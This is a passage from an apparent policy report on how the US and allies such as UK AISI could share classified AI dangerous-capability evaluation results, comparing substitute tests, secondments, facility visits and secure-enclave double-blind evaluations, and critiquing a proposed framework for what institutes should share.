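The calibration would be weak at first because there are few models to compare. If the two tests agreed on 12 out of 12 models, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. The comparison would also cover only existing models, while the ally would want to test new ones. A new model might have learned a dangerous step that the open questions did not cover, or its developer might have accidentally trained it on those questions. NNSA would therefore have to repeat the comparison regularly.

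If an open substitute test predicted the secret result almost perfectly, a classification officer might decide that its selection of questions was itself secret. The problem is smaller in biology, where researchers already publish tests that use harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones.

### Lending people and opening the laboratory

An allied institute could lend a cleared evaluator to the agency that runs the secret test. The evaluator could read the questions, watch the marking and judge whether the testers had tried hard enough to draw out what the model can do. They would need American permission to describe any of this to colleagues at home. But they might be allowed to say that the test was sound, which would make a verdict shared without details much more useful.

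UK AISI has some people suitable for a staff exchange involving classified tests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's roughly 100 employees come from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, so some have presumably held high clearances. But neither Britain nor the United States seems to have announced such an exchange.

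Secondment does not avoid the rules on sharing nuclear information. If NNSA showed a British evaluator a question containing Restricted Data, it would be sharing that data with a foreign government, and would need the same agreement and approvals as if it had sent the question to London. Arranging the clearance and the post could take months. An evaluator who later returned to UK AISI and wrote a nuclear-risk test for AI models might also struggle to show that it did not draw on American secrets.

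In another arrangement, the ally brings its own questions to the secure facility and puts them to a model there. This would help if the model ran only on classified computers or if the developer would not give the ally a copy. The ally could take the answers home if the host allowed it. NNSA or the intelligence agency in charge would have to approve the visit, and the developer would probably have to agree too.

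A December 2010 exercise showed Britain and Norway how difficult such visits can be. Norwegian specialists played inspectors at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, and the organisers told the British hosts to put security first and to help only when asked. The two countries report that the hosts provided no building plans and used ambiguous language about the building's purpose. The inspectors left with an incomplete picture of the site. They could not tell whether someone might secretly remove material, and they worried that the hosts could fake a radiation measurement. Britain and Norway concluded that such visits need long discussions beforehand and clear, agreed procedures.

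Norway and the United Kingdom describe rules that an AI evaluator might well face in a secure laboratory. The hosts took away phones and watches, supplied all the equipment for the high-security area, carried out the measurements themselves and read the visitors' notes before releasing them. The two countries had swapped roles the year before, for an exercise in Norway using a mock weapon.

Under such rules, an evaluator would have trouble confirming that the computer was running the real model and not a weaker version. One check would be to include harmless questions that the ally had already put to the developer's own copy, then compare the answers. Even reasonable checks can cause offence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes a monitoring team that did not expect to justify how it checked equipment and a host team that expected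 an equal say. The monitors found the hosts controlling, and the hosts began to doubt that the monitors wanted to cooperate.

The ally would also have to show its questions to the host, unless the two sides agreed otherwise. That would matter little for published biology questions, but a government with its own weapons secrets might refuse.

### Secure hardware

Computer hardware may offer a way round this last problem. A secure enclave is a computing environment that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the owner of the machine can't read it. The chip also signs a record of the software it is running. The developer and the evaluator both check this record before the developer sends its model and the evaluator sends its questions. The enclave runs only the code that both have approved. When the test is finished, it releases the results and shuts down.

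*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that many earlier proposals for private testing protected only the developer. A 2024 pilot by UK AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined tried to protect both sides. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) explains that Anthropic could see the code that fed biology questions to the model, but not the questions.

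*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for secret material. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes. Moving the data and computing the results took little more than one minute, and people spent the rest of the time reviewing and approving the code.

The technique has since worked with real commercial secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, November 2026) reported two tests of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One used unpublished questions from the AI benchmarking group MLCommons, on subjects including chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. AVERI, a research institute that evaluates AI, graded the answers. In the other, Singapore's AI institute used its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's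 *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the responses, and neither evaluator could see the model's weights.

The technique is still at the pilot stage. The model was small and already old, and it ran on a single graphics chip. Trask and colleagues leave testing the largest models, which need many linked machines, to future work. The evaluators also had to trust Google more than the design is meant to require. Google owned the model, ran the cloud service and helped verify the enclave's record of its software, and AVERI could not inspect all of the code that ran the model.

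Neither test used classified questions. If security officials approved an enclave for classified material, British weapons scientists could put their own questions to an American company's model without showing them to the company. An enclave could also run NNSA's test and send an ally only the verdict, with proof of which model and software had produced it. The ally would still not know whether the questions were any good, and sharing whatever the enclave released would still require legal permission.

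### How the methods compare

The speeds in the table are estimates, except for the tear-line deadlines. They exclude foreign disclosure approval, which could take longer than the work itself.

| Method | Detail the ally receives | Speed | Clearance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tear-line | Main finding and perhaps some reasons | One to seven days for the wording | Lower than for the full report, or none |
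| Bare verdict | Above or below a threshold | Days after the test | None if unclassified |
| Risk indicators | Subjects and patterns that cause concern | Months to write, quick to copy | None, but limited readership |
| Substitute test | Scores on open questions, for any model the ally can test | Months to calibrate, then one or two weeks per model | None |
| Secondment | Possibly the full test, but only for the person lent | Months | High |
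| Visit to a secure facility | The model's answers to the ally's own questions | Weeks or months to arrange | High, or escorted access |
| Secure hardware | Whatever output both sides approve | Short test after long legal and code reviews | Depends on the questions |

An agency can combine these methods. It could send a verdict with error rates as soon as it finishes a test, send a tear-line a week later, and invite one cleared evaluator to check the procedure. For nuclear findings, this would give most allies far more information than they could get by asking for the test questions.

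### A proposal for deciding what to share

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to share with the international network. The institutes would first ask whether sharing the information would build trust, agreement or ability among the members. They would then ask whether it was commercially sensitive, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or endanger national security.

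The answers sort information into three groups. The proposal does not address nuclear or biological findings separately, so the last column of the table is an inference.

| Group | Examples in the proposal | Likely nuclear and biological material |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers", shared by default | Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of AI incidents | General advice on running a biological test |
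| "Gray Area", decided case by case | Detailed test methods, risk forecasts, results shared after a model's release | Biological scores for a released model, substitute tests |
| "High Trust", withheld from the network but perhaps shared with close allies | Results shared before release, access to unreleased models, company secrets | Biological findings on an unreleased model, most nuclear findings |

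The proposal's approach to sharing methods is sensible. Institutes lose little by sharing standards and software, and members of a network can make better use of any result if they all know how to run the test. The proposal also accounts for the risk that detailed instructions for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities could help an attacker.

Thurnherr's use of release dates works less well for weapons. Thurnherr restricts results more tightly before release, mainly because a leak could help a developer's competitors or a rival country, and damage the developer's trust in the institute. Those dangers shrink once the model is public, but the danger from terrorists may grow, because they could learn from a leaked finding which available model to use. Before release, they would first have to steal the model. An early warning is also more useful to an ally, since the developer can still add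 safeguards and health officials have time to prepare. So there is a good case for telling a few allies about a serious biological finding before release, and for being more careful with the details afterwards.

The groups are also too broad. Thurnherr acknowledges that results on one topic may be much more sensitive than results on another, and suggests dividing the groups further. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which Thurnherr co-wrote, notes that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks involve national security information that could leak to a partner. For these subjects, it would be better to sort the warning, the score and the test questions separately.

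Trust also isn't always enough, because sharing nuclear secrets requires a legal agreement. And the proposal addresses the AI institutes, but NNSA or an intelligence agency would own many of the most important results.

Thurnherr expected the framework to need frequent changes, partly because Britain or the United States might lose its privileged access to information, as UK AISI briefly did in September 2026.
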